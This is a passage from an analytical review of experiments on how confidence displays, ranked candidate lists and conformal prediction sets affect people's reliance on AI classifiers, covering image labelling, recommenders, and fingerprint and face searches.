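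The extra labels also make the switching figures harder to interpret, because those figures count any change of answer. Someone who sees 16 shaded labels can switch to the second-darkest, so the 56% rise with the weakest classifier may not mean that people followed its top label more often.

### One label or five

An earlier master's thesis, *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (Subramanian, 2021), varied the number of labels and the display separately. In it, 286 people typed what they saw in 24 photographs. One group got no suggestions. The others got one label or five from AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with or without an unnumbered bar for each score.

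| What participants saw | Exact label | Exact label or synonym | Self-rated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| One label | 46% | 56% | 71% |
| One label with a bar | 49% | 58% | 66% |
| Five labels, alphabetical | 47% | 58% | 67% |
| Five labels, ranked | 49% | 60% | 73% |
| Five labels, ranked, with bars | 50% | 61% | 73% |

Any suggestion helped a great deal, but the differences between types of suggestion were small. When synonyms counted as correct, the two groups shown five ranked labels together scored 61%, against 57% for the two groups shown one label, a significant difference (p < 0.01). The bars added one or two points, which was not significant. When only exact labels counted, the effects of the bars and the extra labels were closer in size, with each adding one to three points.

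The 14% rise in odds in the experiment with green shading also amounts to roughly four points. Seeing the alternatives, rather than the colour, could therefore account for the whole gain. With a weak classifier, the same alternatives might only distract people.

A bar beside a single label seems to have made people less sure of themselves (66% against 71% without it), while bars beside five labels made no difference. Subramanian's thesis doesn't report a direct test of the five-point difference. Subramanian suggests that bars help people sort through several labels but only lower their confidence when there is just one. This is plausible, because someone who sees a short bar beside "otter" learns that the label is doubtful but gets no other animal to consider.

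### Percentages beside plants and animals

In the follow-up, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) made the display more noticeable by putting a percentage and a coloured bar beside each label (*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*). The bar was green above 75%, yellow from 51% to 75%, orange from 26% to 50% and red below that.

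The 201 participants identified 19 photographs of plants and 13 of animals. Each photograph came with six labels. Five were AlexNet's, and the sixth was the right answer if AlexNet had missed it or another wrong label if it hadn't. Participants first picked from the six labels in random order, then picked again with the labels in AlexNet's order. About half also saw the scores when they picked the second time. Both groups had the same labels in the same order, so the difference between them is due to the scores, which the experiment with green shading could not establish.

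| | Before advice | Ranked labels | Ranked labels with scores | AlexNet's top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The scores raised accuracy by about five points overall (p < 0.001), the clearest benefit of a confidence display in any of the image experiments described here. A participant who always chose the top label would have been right 59% of the time. Participants' accuracy was seven points below that without scores and two points below it with them. It also varied less between participants when scores were shown, with the standard deviation falling from 9 points to 5. We would expect both changes if the scores led people to copy AlexNet more often, which may not be the benefit that designers want.

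The scores could also have helped people notice when the top label was weak and another was better. Subramanian and colleagues report accuracy but not how often people accepted a wrong top label, so over-reliance may have gone up or down. Colour was of limited use for catching mistakes with their photographs. On 14 of the 32, the right answer had a score of 25% or less and therefore a red bar, so anyone who rejected every red label would have got all 14 wrong.

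The paper concludes that the scores improved accuracy for plants but not for animals, and links this to people knowing less about plants. The analysis doesn't really support the contrast. For animals, the raw gap between the groups (59% against 63%) is about three standard errors wide. The non-significant test comes from a model that includes an interaction with self-rated knowledge, so it estimates the effect for someone with a knowledge rating of zero, on a scale that starts at one. The scores probably improved accuracy for animals too, though the gain may well be larger for plants.

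The scores hardly changed people's average self-rated confidence (56% without them and 58% with them). Without scores, people who claimed to know a lot about animals were much more confident than people who claimed to know little, although they weren't reliably more accurate. With scores, this gap in confidence largely disappeared, because the self-declared experts were less confident and the novices more so. This brought both groups' confidence closer to their actual performance. The pattern for plants was similar but weaker, and nobody in the group with scores claimed to know plants well.

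The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the added percentages made this display succeed where the plain bars had failed. In the earlier experiment, people typed their own answers, and a score for "hermit crab" is of little use to someone who types "shell". In the later one, they chose from a list with a score beside every option.

### Bars, percentages and traffic-light colours compared

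In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) compared the formats. Their 74 participants, mostly university students, checked AlexNet's labels on 160 photographs, 40 with each of four interfaces. The control interface showed only the label. Another added a percentage, a third coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, and the last showed a bar graph of AlexNet's five most probable labels.

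Half the labels were wrong, and half the photographs were cropped and blurred. For each photograph, participants used sliders to rate the label's accuracy and their trust in the classifier. They then kept the label or typed a new one.

| Interface | Trust (0 to 100) | Labels accepted | Seconds per photograph | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
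| Red, yellow or green label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Bar graph of five labels | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

The differences in trust were not significant (p = 0.18). Ingram and colleagues had predicted that confidence information would raise trust overall, but that is a questionable goal when half the labels are wrong. A good display would raise trust in correct labels and lower it in wrong ones, which might leave the average unchanged. The researchers also checked for this and found no sign that any display widened the gap in trust between correct and wrong labels.

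Trust is an awkward measure. The review *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) points out that measuring trust can end up as an argument against transparency. It cites a survey in which chart makers said they left out uncertainty because it might reduce trust in their conclusions.

Acceptance rates are more informative. On clear photographs, people accepted 87% of correct labels and only 7% of wrong ones. On unclear photographs, they accepted 60% of correct labels and 31% of wrong ones. These pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6 for clear photographs and 0.75 for unclear ones, so people were much better at telling correct labels from wrong ones when the photograph was clear.

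People therefore most needed help with the unclear photographs. Ingram and colleagues applied the blur when they displayed the photographs, so AlexNet apparently worked from sharper pictures than the participants did. Its scores could have given people information they couldn't see for themselves. Yet the researchers found no interaction between the interface and either the clarity of the photograph or the correctness of the label. The interface had an overall effect on acceptance (p < 0.05), but acceptance ranged only from 45.3% to 47.3%, and no two interfaces differed significantly.

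Participants liked the confidence displays even though the displays helped them little. Only 7% preferred the plain label, and half preferred the bar graph, which also took them the longest to use. The people who judged film genres also liked their bars, which helped them just as little.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the gain on plants and animals. In the plant-and-animal experiment, people could improve just by following AlexNet more often, because its top label was right far more often than their own first answers. In Ingram's experiment, accepting every label gained nothing, because half the labels were wrong under every interface. But the displays also didn't make people noticeably more willing to accept labels, so the experiments must differ in some other way. Perhaps it matters that participants who doubted a label in Ingram's experiment usually had to think of a replacement,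 while those in the plant-and-animal experiment could pick the next label on the list.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that showed people an AI system's uncertainty and describes their results as mixed. Differences in the amount of information shown may partly explain this. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) concludes that a moderate amount of uncertainty information best supports appropriate reliance. Large amounts still helped people form a more accurate picture of the system, but did not make it seem more transparent. The five-label bar graph loosely fits that conclusion, since people took longest with it and made no better decisions.

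### Size, saturation and transparency

Size has the least evidence behind it. *Trusting AI* (Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel, 2025) appears at first to compare it with two other visual codes. The researchers showed 147 people scenes from simple computer games, with predictions they had made up but presented as an AI system's. Participants chose a move after seeing a yes-or-no prediction, then chose again after seeing the same scene with the uncertainty drawn in.

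| Visual code | Game | What it showed | Participants who changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Pac-Man | Thicker arrows for a ghost's likelier paths | 24% |
| Saturation | Football penalty | Brighter green for shots likelier to score | 56% |
| Transparency | Minesweeper | More vivid squares for more certain predictions | 11% |

Each code appeared in only one game, so the comparison can't show whether the 56% was an effect of saturation, of the football game or of both. Choosing where to aim a penalty is largely guesswork, so people may change their minds easily whatever the display. In Minesweeper, a square is either safe or deadly and green marked a probable mine, so people may not step on a green square just because the green is fainter.

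The Pac-Man scenes also have the same flaw as the experiment with green shading. Players saw only the ghost's most probable path in the yes-or-no version, but up to four paths in the version with uncertainty. More importantly for catching errors, Reyes and colleagues counted changed decisions without measuring whether the new decisions were better.

The paper reports that size had a greater effect than transparency on trust in the AI system and on people's confidence in their own decisions. It gives identical test statistics for both outcomes, which is probably a copying mistake in at least one of them. Participants said they preferred saturation to size and found it more intuitive.

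Thicker arrows are also very different from larger labels. The closest research on word size is about tag clouds, clusters of keywords that websites print larger or bolder the more popular they are. *Seeing Things in the Clouds* (Bateman, Gutwin and Nacenta, 2008) studied which features of a tag draw a viewer's attention and found that font size, font weight, saturation and colour were the most important. In an eye-tracking experiment on tag clouds, people remembered large tags better than medium or small ones, wherever the tags appeared in the cloud.

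Tag clouds use type size to draw attention to the biggest words, but this is less obviously useful for checking labels. If type size follows the confidence score, people will look first at the labels that least need checking and may miss a weakly supported label in small type. However, a wrong label won't mislead someone who never notices it. Which effect matters more depends on the task, since a person searching for photographs of robins can ignore the small labels, while a person cleaning up a catalogue has to find the wrong ones.

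No published experiment appears to isolate how label size affects people's ability to detect weakly supported labels. Researchers could easily test this by showing all participants the same labels in the same order, in one size for half of them and scaled by score for the rest, and comparing d′ between the groups. They would need to balance word length across high and low scores, since long words look bigger.

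### Understanding a display and believing it

A confidence display can fail because people misread it, or because they read it correctly but don't use it. Shani, Rokach and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, an early-2010s study of recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or news stories. A system that must always suggest, say, three items will sometimes have to include weak ones.

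Shani and colleagues first tested 11 displays with 32 engineering students. Each student saw a recommended song with a display of the system's confidence, and answered whether the system was confident and roughly how confident. Students did best with a dial like a car's fuel gauge and with a plain arrow that was either green and pointing up or red and pointing down. They did worst with a row of five stars in which the coloured part marked the range where the predicted rating might fall. The researchers think this display looked too much like an ordinary star rating.

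The arrow can express only two levels of confidence, so for the main experiment the researchers chose the fuel gauge, a row of bars like the signal strength on a phone, and the star display as an example of a bad design. The 160 participants, mostly students, judged the relevance of recommendations, which were either films similar to a given film or lists of tags for a photograph. To make a bad list, the researchers replaced some or all of the right tags with ones that often accompany them on other photographs. For example, a beach scene without a surfer might be tagged "surfing". These tags are much like the weakly supported labels of a real classifier, which are usually plausible in general but wrong for the item.

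The researchers picked the confidence scores at random instead of taking them from a model. Relevant items got scores from a high range and irrelevant items got scores from a low range, except that in 10% of queries an irrelevant item got a high score. In most queries, therefore, a participant could have found the right answer from the confidence display without looking at the photograph.

Even so, the displays did not make people more accurate. For the tag lists, this is partly because people did well without help. On films, where they did worse, the displays still made no significant difference. The displays also slowed people down. Participants took more than 30 seconds to recognize a relevant tag list with a display and less than 25 seconds without one. When asked whether the displays had helped them, 22% said yes, 36% said "somewhat" and 42% said no.

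People evidently turned to the display when they were unsure, rather than using it as a substitute for looking at the item. When an irrelevant item had a high score, they rated it relevant more often than when it had a low score or none (p < 0.05), and "don't know" answers fell by almost the same amount. The false score seems to have swayed mainly people who would otherwise have answered "don't know". This kind of over-reliance is worrying because the people with the least evidence of their own are also the least able to notice that the score is wrong.

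Low confidence doesn't always put people off. Shani and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by McNee and colleagues on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which a picture of dice marked risky suggestions. Participants avoided the marked films when the task called for a safe choice and looked for them when it called for an adventurous one. This makes sense for films, where a doubtful suggestion may turn out to be a discovery, but people have no similar reason to seek out doubtful labels on photographs.

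The effect of false scores also depended on when people first saw the displays. About half the participants had them from the start, and the others judged items unaided for the first half of the session. Those who started unaided were less likely to believe a high score on an irrelevant item (p < 0.04). Shani and colleagues conclude that people need a few encounters with a display before they trust it. The same data could also mean that people who had practised judging for themselves kept doing so. In a longer session, the participants who started unaided would have caught up with the others if trust simply takes time, but not if practice protects people from false scores. Shani and colleagues advise caution because the sessions were short and nobody was using a real system for their own purposes.

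## Ranked candidates in fingerprint and face searches

When police search a database of fingerprints or faces, accepting a wrong candidate can put an innocent person in prison, whereas accepting a wrong label in the image experiments harmed nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026, and one man was locked up for 17 months.

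The candidates in these searches are prints or photographs instead of labels, but the examiner still has to accept the right one, if it is there, and reject the others. A false identification therefore counts as over-reliance and a missed match as under-reliance.

### What a rank leaves out

Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe fingerprint searches in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. An examiner uploads a mark from a crime scene to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The system finds features such as the points where ridges end or fork, and compares their relative positions with those in the prints in its database. It returns a list of the most similar prints, and an examiner typically compares the top 10 or 20 with the mark. Face searches work similarly, often starting from a surveillance image.

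The order of the list itself conveys confidence. In its design guidance, Apple suggests that app developers consider ordering results in a way that implies confidence. It also tells them to check that confidence values match the quality of the results, and generally to avoid showing results when confidence is low. Police can't easily leave out low-scoring candidates, because a smudged fingerprint may give even the right person a low score.

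Suppose a system gives three candidates probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in one search and 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in another. Without the probabilities, the two lists look alike, as the lists for the sharp and blurred bird photographs did. If the probabilities are accurate, an examiner who always picks the top candidate will be wrong in 2% of searches like the first and 66% of searches like the second.

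Real search scores usually measure similarity, so they needn't add up to 1. The system returns a list even when the right person isn't in the database, and the most similar stranger then ranks first. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that could fool an examiner. If one stranger's print in a million were similar enough, a database of 3,000 prints would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, while a database of 10 million would contain about ten, and the search would rank those near the top. Gibb and Riemen describe the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield in the 2004 Madrid bombing case as the first AFIS-related error to become known worldwide.

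### Fingerprint lists in ordinary casework

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested how a candidate's rank affects working examiners. The 23 examiners believed they were doing routine casework, so the test was more realistic than most in this field. Dror and colleagues published the ranking experiment as a journal article in 2012.

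The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched each against the prints of about 3,000 people. Half the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20. They made five versions of each list. One had no true match, and the other four placed the true match first, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared at different ranks. Examiners had to judge every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match. This produced 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

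| Position of the true match | Top | Near the top | Low | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed (excluded or judged inconclusive) | 26.2% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 26.3% |

Examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches. They missed matches at the bottom of the list as often as those at the top, and position had no significant overall effect (p = 0.34). With about 460 true matches per position, the experiment could have been too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

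Examiners spent significantly longer looking at a true match when it was at the top of the list than when it was anywhere else. This was true even compared with the bottom position, where the recorded time included pressing extra buttons to submit the list.

Dror and Wertheim argue that position leads to misses when examiners work quickly. Their regression model, where *t* is the time spent on the comparison, comes to

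$$\ln\frac{P(\text{miss})}{1-P(\text{miss})} = \begin{cases}0.62-0.31\ln t & \text{if the match is at the top}\\ 1.97-0.59\ln t & \text{if it is lower down}\end{cases}$$

The paper gives no unit for *t*. If it is seconds, an examiner who spends 20 seconds on a true match has a 42% chance of missing it when it is at the top of the list and a 55% chance when it is lower down. At 400 seconds, the chances are 22% at the top and 17% lower down. The two curves cross at about 130 seconds, which helps explain why position made no difference overall.

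The difference between positions at short times was a significant interaction (p = 0.007), but it is hard to interpret because examiners chose how long to look. Someone who normally lingers over the first candidate may decide quickly only when the match is obvious. Quick decisions at rank 15 probably include a larger share of difficult prints that the examiner didn't study properly. Quick decisions lower down the list would then include more misses, even if moving a match down the list never caused one.

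Examiners made only 49 false identifications. Dror and Wertheim classed 37 of these as possible clerical errors because the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, probably by misclicking. The other 12 amount to about one in 300 lists. False identifications clustered in the first two positions of the list, with or without the possible misclicks.

Examiners may misidentify the first candidate because they lower their standards for it, or because the search algorithm puts the most similar prints near the top and similar prints are easier to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reject the similarity explanation because some false identifications occurred when the true match was lower in the same list. That doesn't rule it out, since a close lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match appears further down. The evidence is also thin, because examiners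 made only four false identifications in the 20-candidate lists that contained a true match, and none remain after excluding possible misclicks.

Dror and Wertheim moved only the true match in the fingerprint experiment, although Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe it as randomizing the order of the search results. Randomizing the order would have separated rank from similarity.

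A follow-up experiment with new marks scrambled whole lists. Scrambling raised the odds of missing a true match by 47% (p = 0.004). Assuming half the lists were scrambled, the miss rate rose from about 21% to 29%. The scrambled matches appeared beside lower scores, 1,539 on average instead of 2,936, so examiners may have been responding to the score, the rank or both. However, a third experiment found no effect of scrambling (p = 0.57) or position (p = 0.88) on misses.

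The follow-up produced 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top of the list. In the 10-candidate lists, scrambling the order more than tripled the odds of a false identification (p = 0.025). The analysis of position pooled scrambled and unscrambled lists, but the scrambled lists alone would give much better evidence of whether listing a stranger's print first makes it look like a match.

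Dror and Wertheim also widened the gaps between scores, making some candidates look unusually strong. This had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment, and they conclude that examiners respond more to rank than to scores. In the third experiment, however, examiners spent longer on true matches that had higher scores, so they did notice the scores or something associated with them.

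### Random scores and labels on faces

Judgements may be easier to influence in face searches, because people are bad at matching strangers' faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite simulated searches in which even professional examiners made errors about 30% of the time.

In their own experiment, 149 American adults without special training compared a surveillance image of a robber with three photographs. The photographs were presented as matches from a face recognition program, but the researchers chose them from public images of similar-looking and presumably innocent people. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The faces appeared in random order, so each face was equally likely to get each score.

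| Score | Position | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | First | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | Second | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | Third | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated faces with higher scores as more similar to the robber's. But the first face always had the highest score and the last face the lowest, so the order of the faces could explain some or all of the difference in ratings.

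The effect also appeared only in the ratings. Of the 110 participants who identified someone as the robber, 38 chose the candidate with a score of 98 and 37 chose the one with a score of 84. Stewart and Kukucka nevertheless write that automation bias impeded attempts to identify perpetrators. Their data support an effect on perceived similarity but don't show that scores led people to accuse a particular candidate. With so few identifications, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Many participants may also have paid little attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

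Background information had a clearer effect. In a companion task with different faces, a randomly chosen candidate who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, compared with 26% for one who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime and 23% for one who had supposedly served in the Coast Guard. Background information may influence people more than scores do, though Stewart and Kukucka point out that this task used Black faces and the task with scores used White faces.

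Because none of the candidates was the robber, the study can't show whether scores affect how well people tell right candidates from wrong ones. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) could test this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* because half of their 12 face pairs showed the same person and half showed different people. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Some saw only the faces, while others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. The researchers balanced the labels so that each pair appeared with both.

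| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A "same person" label made volunteers more willing to judge a pair of faces a match, whether or not it was one. Sensitivity (d′) did not change detectably, while the bias *c* fell from 0.27 with the "different people" label to 0.05 with the "same person" label. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how much similarity people required, not how well they could tell faces apart. The computer's labels had almost exactly the same effect as the human's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%).

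The label biased volunteers' judgements, but its influence was weak. Across the two kinds of pair, volunteers were right on average about 77.5% of the time when the label was correct, 70.5% when it was wrong and 75.5% with no label. If they responded to a perfect computer in the same way, its labels would raise their accuracy by only two points. The computer would have to be right more than 71% of the time to help at all. These figures are rough because the differences behind them are small. The label's influence can grow when faces are harder to see, as *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found with masked faces.

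Signal detection theory can't distinguish a label that makes two faces look more alike from one that makes people require less similarity to accept a match. Suppose someone accepts a pair when its perceived similarity exceeds 5. Adding 1 to the perceived similarity of every pair has the same effect on acceptances as lowering the threshold to 4. The ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's study are consistent with scores changing what people see, but participants could also have raised their ratings out of deference to the program.

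### Hiding the scores or shuffling the list

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and randomizing the order of the candidates. The Dutch national police are considering both measures, according to Gibb and Riemen, who say more research is needed first. Alternatively, Stewart and Kukucka suggest revealing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. The examiner could then revise the decision, but the change would be on record.

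Telling people to ignore the output is unlikely to be enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels despite instructions to disregard them. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, note that police officers are sometimes told to ignore similarity percentages. They had 180 untrained people search ranked lists of 50 faces, modelled on the lists in the Italian police system. Some saw percentages, some saw them with an instruction to ignore them, and some saw none. All three groups saw the faces in order of similarity, so the comparison tests the effect of the percentages, not the ranking. The study's abstract reports only effects of layout. When the target was absent, people made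 fewer false identifications if they saw many faces at once than if they saw four or one at a time.

Hiding a similarity score can do harm if the system's decision stays on the screen. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, reports that people were equally accurate whether they saw a highly accurate system's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision. But when they saw only the decision, they leaned further towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. People can tell that a case is hard from a score near the cut-off, but not from the decision alone.

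A more obvious drawback of shuffling is that it discards the ranking, which can be very informative. Grother (2026) put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The portrait came up first for photographs in shadow, in full profile and tilted by as much as 55 degrees. This demonstration used only one man's face, so it doesn't estimate accuracy, but it shows how much information a shuffled list could lose.

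Gibb and Riemen consider a fingerprint system that puts 95% of its hits at rank 1. They worry that examiners will pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. Suppose half of all searches return a list of 20 that includes the right person. The top candidate then has a 47.5% chance of being the match, and each of the others has about a 0.13% chance. An examiner with limited time should look longer at the top candidate, so the uneven inspection times in Dror and Wertheim's experiment don't in themselves show poor judgement. But the match is still among the lower candidates in one search out of 40. An agency that ran 10,000 searches a year and never looked past rank 1 would miss 250 matches a year. For one of Grother's harder photographs, only one algorithm returned his portrait, at rank 15.

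How much work shuffling adds also depends on when examiners may stop. If they stop at the match, they need about 1.5 comparisons on average with this ranking and 10.5 with a shuffled list. If they must compare every candidate, as Dror and Wertheim's examiners did, shuffling adds no comparisons but removes a guide to which candidates deserve the most time. Dror and Wertheim don't recommend random order yet, because nobody has established whether the information in the ranking outweighs the bias it introduces. Their results with scrambled lists don't answer this question, because the examiners had no reason to think the order was meaningless. Examiners who knew that a list was shuffled might search it more evenly.

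The case for shuffling is stronger when an examiner's conclusion will serve as evidence in court. Stewart and Kukucka warn that if a high score has influenced the examiner, a court that hears both the search result and the examiner's opinion may count the same evidence twice. Revealing the ranking only after the examiner has recorded an opinion avoids much of this problem without discarding the information.

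The Dutch police's workflow already provides some of the same protection. After a hit, two more examiners independently analyse the mark before seeing the proposed print. After a failed search, another examiner encodes the mark again and repeats the search. Together, the two steps guard against misses as well as false identifications, which matters because misses are far more common. Gibb and Riemen cite a study of examiners that found a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a false-negative rate of 7.5%.

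## Short lists of likely labels compared with prediction sets

Like fingerprint search systems, many classifiers present a list of fixed length. For example, a plant-identification app might list the three highest-scoring species for every photograph, which is a top-k list with k = 3. The list includes two weakly supported species even if the first has nearly all the model's confidence. If confidence is spread across many species, the right one may rank fourth and be left out.

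Unlike a short list of likely labels, a prediction set varies in length, which can show users which photographs were hard for the model to classify. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether this helps people choose the right label. One found a clear benefit, while the other found that the benefit depended on the photograph.

### Building a prediction set

The usual method is conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common version with four steps:

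1. Set aside *n* items with known labels that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration items.
2. Give each one a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label.
3. Choose a coverage of 1 − α, sort the misfit scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold *q*.
4. For a new item, keep every label whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold:

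$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration items have misfit scores of 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.92. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.75, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. A label stays in the set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If a new photograph has candidate labels with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, its set contains the first two.

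The coverage follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration items, the misfit score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the ten scores. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true label with a probability of 80%. In general,

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

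The argument holds even if the classifier's scores are uncalibrated or poor, though a poor classifier needs longer sets to reach the same coverage. It assumes that the new and old items are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Someone who calibrates the app on sharp photographs and then uses it on blurred ones loses the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over items and over possible draws of the calibration items. With nine calibration items, a particular threshold's coverage will typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points, compared with a point or so with a thousand.

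The guarantee also does not apply to each photograph separately. With the same threshold, the sharp bird photograph from earlier (61% robin, 22% redstart) gets a set containing only robin. The blurred one (32% robin, 26% redstart, 23% bluethroat) gets robin and redstart. If the scores are accurate, these sets have a 61% and a 58% chance of containing the right bird. Sets for other photographs must have higher chances to bring the average up to the guaranteed level. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes call such sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which is a misreading.

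### What leaves the list

In the worked example, users don't see the labels at 0.10 and 0.05, so those labels can't mislead them. They still see the label at 0.30, and if the interface shows neither scores nor order, they can't tell that the model rated it less likely than the label at 0.55.

If the scores are accurate, the true label will be one of the two hidden ones 15% of the time. The designer can make this less likely by requiring higher coverage. For 90% coverage, the threshold becomes the ninth-smallest misfit score, 0.92, and every label with a probability of at least 0.08 stays. The set then has three labels, including the weakly supported one at 0.10, so reducing the risk of hiding the true label means showing more labels that are probably wrong.

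Whether it is acceptable to hide a label with a 10% probability depends on what the label is. Someone sorting holiday photographs can do without it, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom needs to see it if it names a deadly species. The basic method counts every missing label equally, whatever the consequences.

People may also treat a label's absence from a prediction set as stronger evidence than it is. Hullman and colleagues give an example, adapted here to birds. A birdwatcher thinks a bird is a robin with probability 1/2, a redstart with probability 1/3 and a bluethroat with probability 1/6. She then sees a set with 95% coverage that contains only redstart and bluethroat. The 95% is an average over many sets. If she takes it as the chance that this particular set contains the right label, her probability for robin falls from 50% to 5%, and redstart becomes her first choice at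 63%, with bluethroat at 32%.

### When a short set means confidence

The simple rule has a flaw. If five species each score 0.20, none reaches 0.25 and the set is empty, so one of the most doubtful photographs gets the shortest list. Both of the 2024 experiments used a different misfit score, from a method called regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS):

$$s(y) = (\text{probability of all labels ranked above } y) + u\,p_y + \lambda \max(0,\ \text{rank}_y - k)$$

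Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the last term penalizes labels beyond rank *k* to keep the sets short. If we leave out the penalty and set *u* to 1, the score is the running total of the probabilities. The totals are 0.61, 0.83, 0.97 and 1 for the sharp bird photograph, and 0.32, 0.58, 0.81 and 1 for the blurred one. A threshold of 0.85 would give the sharp photograph two labels and the blurred one three.

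With this kind of score, set length can be quite informative. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, built sets for 25,000 ordinary photographs with 1,000 possible labels, aiming for 95% coverage. About 56% of the sets had a single label, which was right 96% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the classifier's top label across all photographs. A user who saw just one label therefore had good reason to accept it. About 5% of the sets contained the right label 97% of the time but had more than 100 labels for users to search through.

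### Prediction sets against three fixed suggestions

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with top-3 lists on three tasks. In the first, participants named an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. In the second, they chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment. In the third, they sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into types such as athlete or political party.

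Each task had 150 participants, divided equally between no help, a top-3 list and a prediction set. All participants could see every possible label and choose any of them. Those with suggestions also saw how often such suggestions contained the right answer, in a line such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". They saw no scores, and the suggestions were not in order of confidence.

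The researchers first measured how often the top-3 lists contained the right label in calibration data, then built prediction sets with the same target coverage. Without this step, one display could have performed better just because it contained the right label more often.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's top label correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
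| Top-3 list contains the right label | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Prediction set contains the right label | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of prediction set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| People more accurate with top-3 list than with no help | p = 0.1 | p = 0.00005 | p = 0.003 |
| People more accurate with prediction set than with top-3 list | p = 0.01 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.0008 |

Participants did better with prediction sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks. The tests were one-sided, but all three p-values would still be below 0.05 if doubled. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists, although the sets contained the right emotion slightly less often. Neither display made people consistently faster.

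Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one label. In those cases, a top-3 list adds two weakly supported labels to an answer in which the model has very high confidence, and a participant who can't see the order has to choose among all three. This is fairly direct evidence that removing weakly supported labels can help. But a single label also signals that the model is confident, and Cresswell and colleagues credit both effects without separating them. An experimenter could separate them by giving some people the top-3 list with a note on whether the model was confident.

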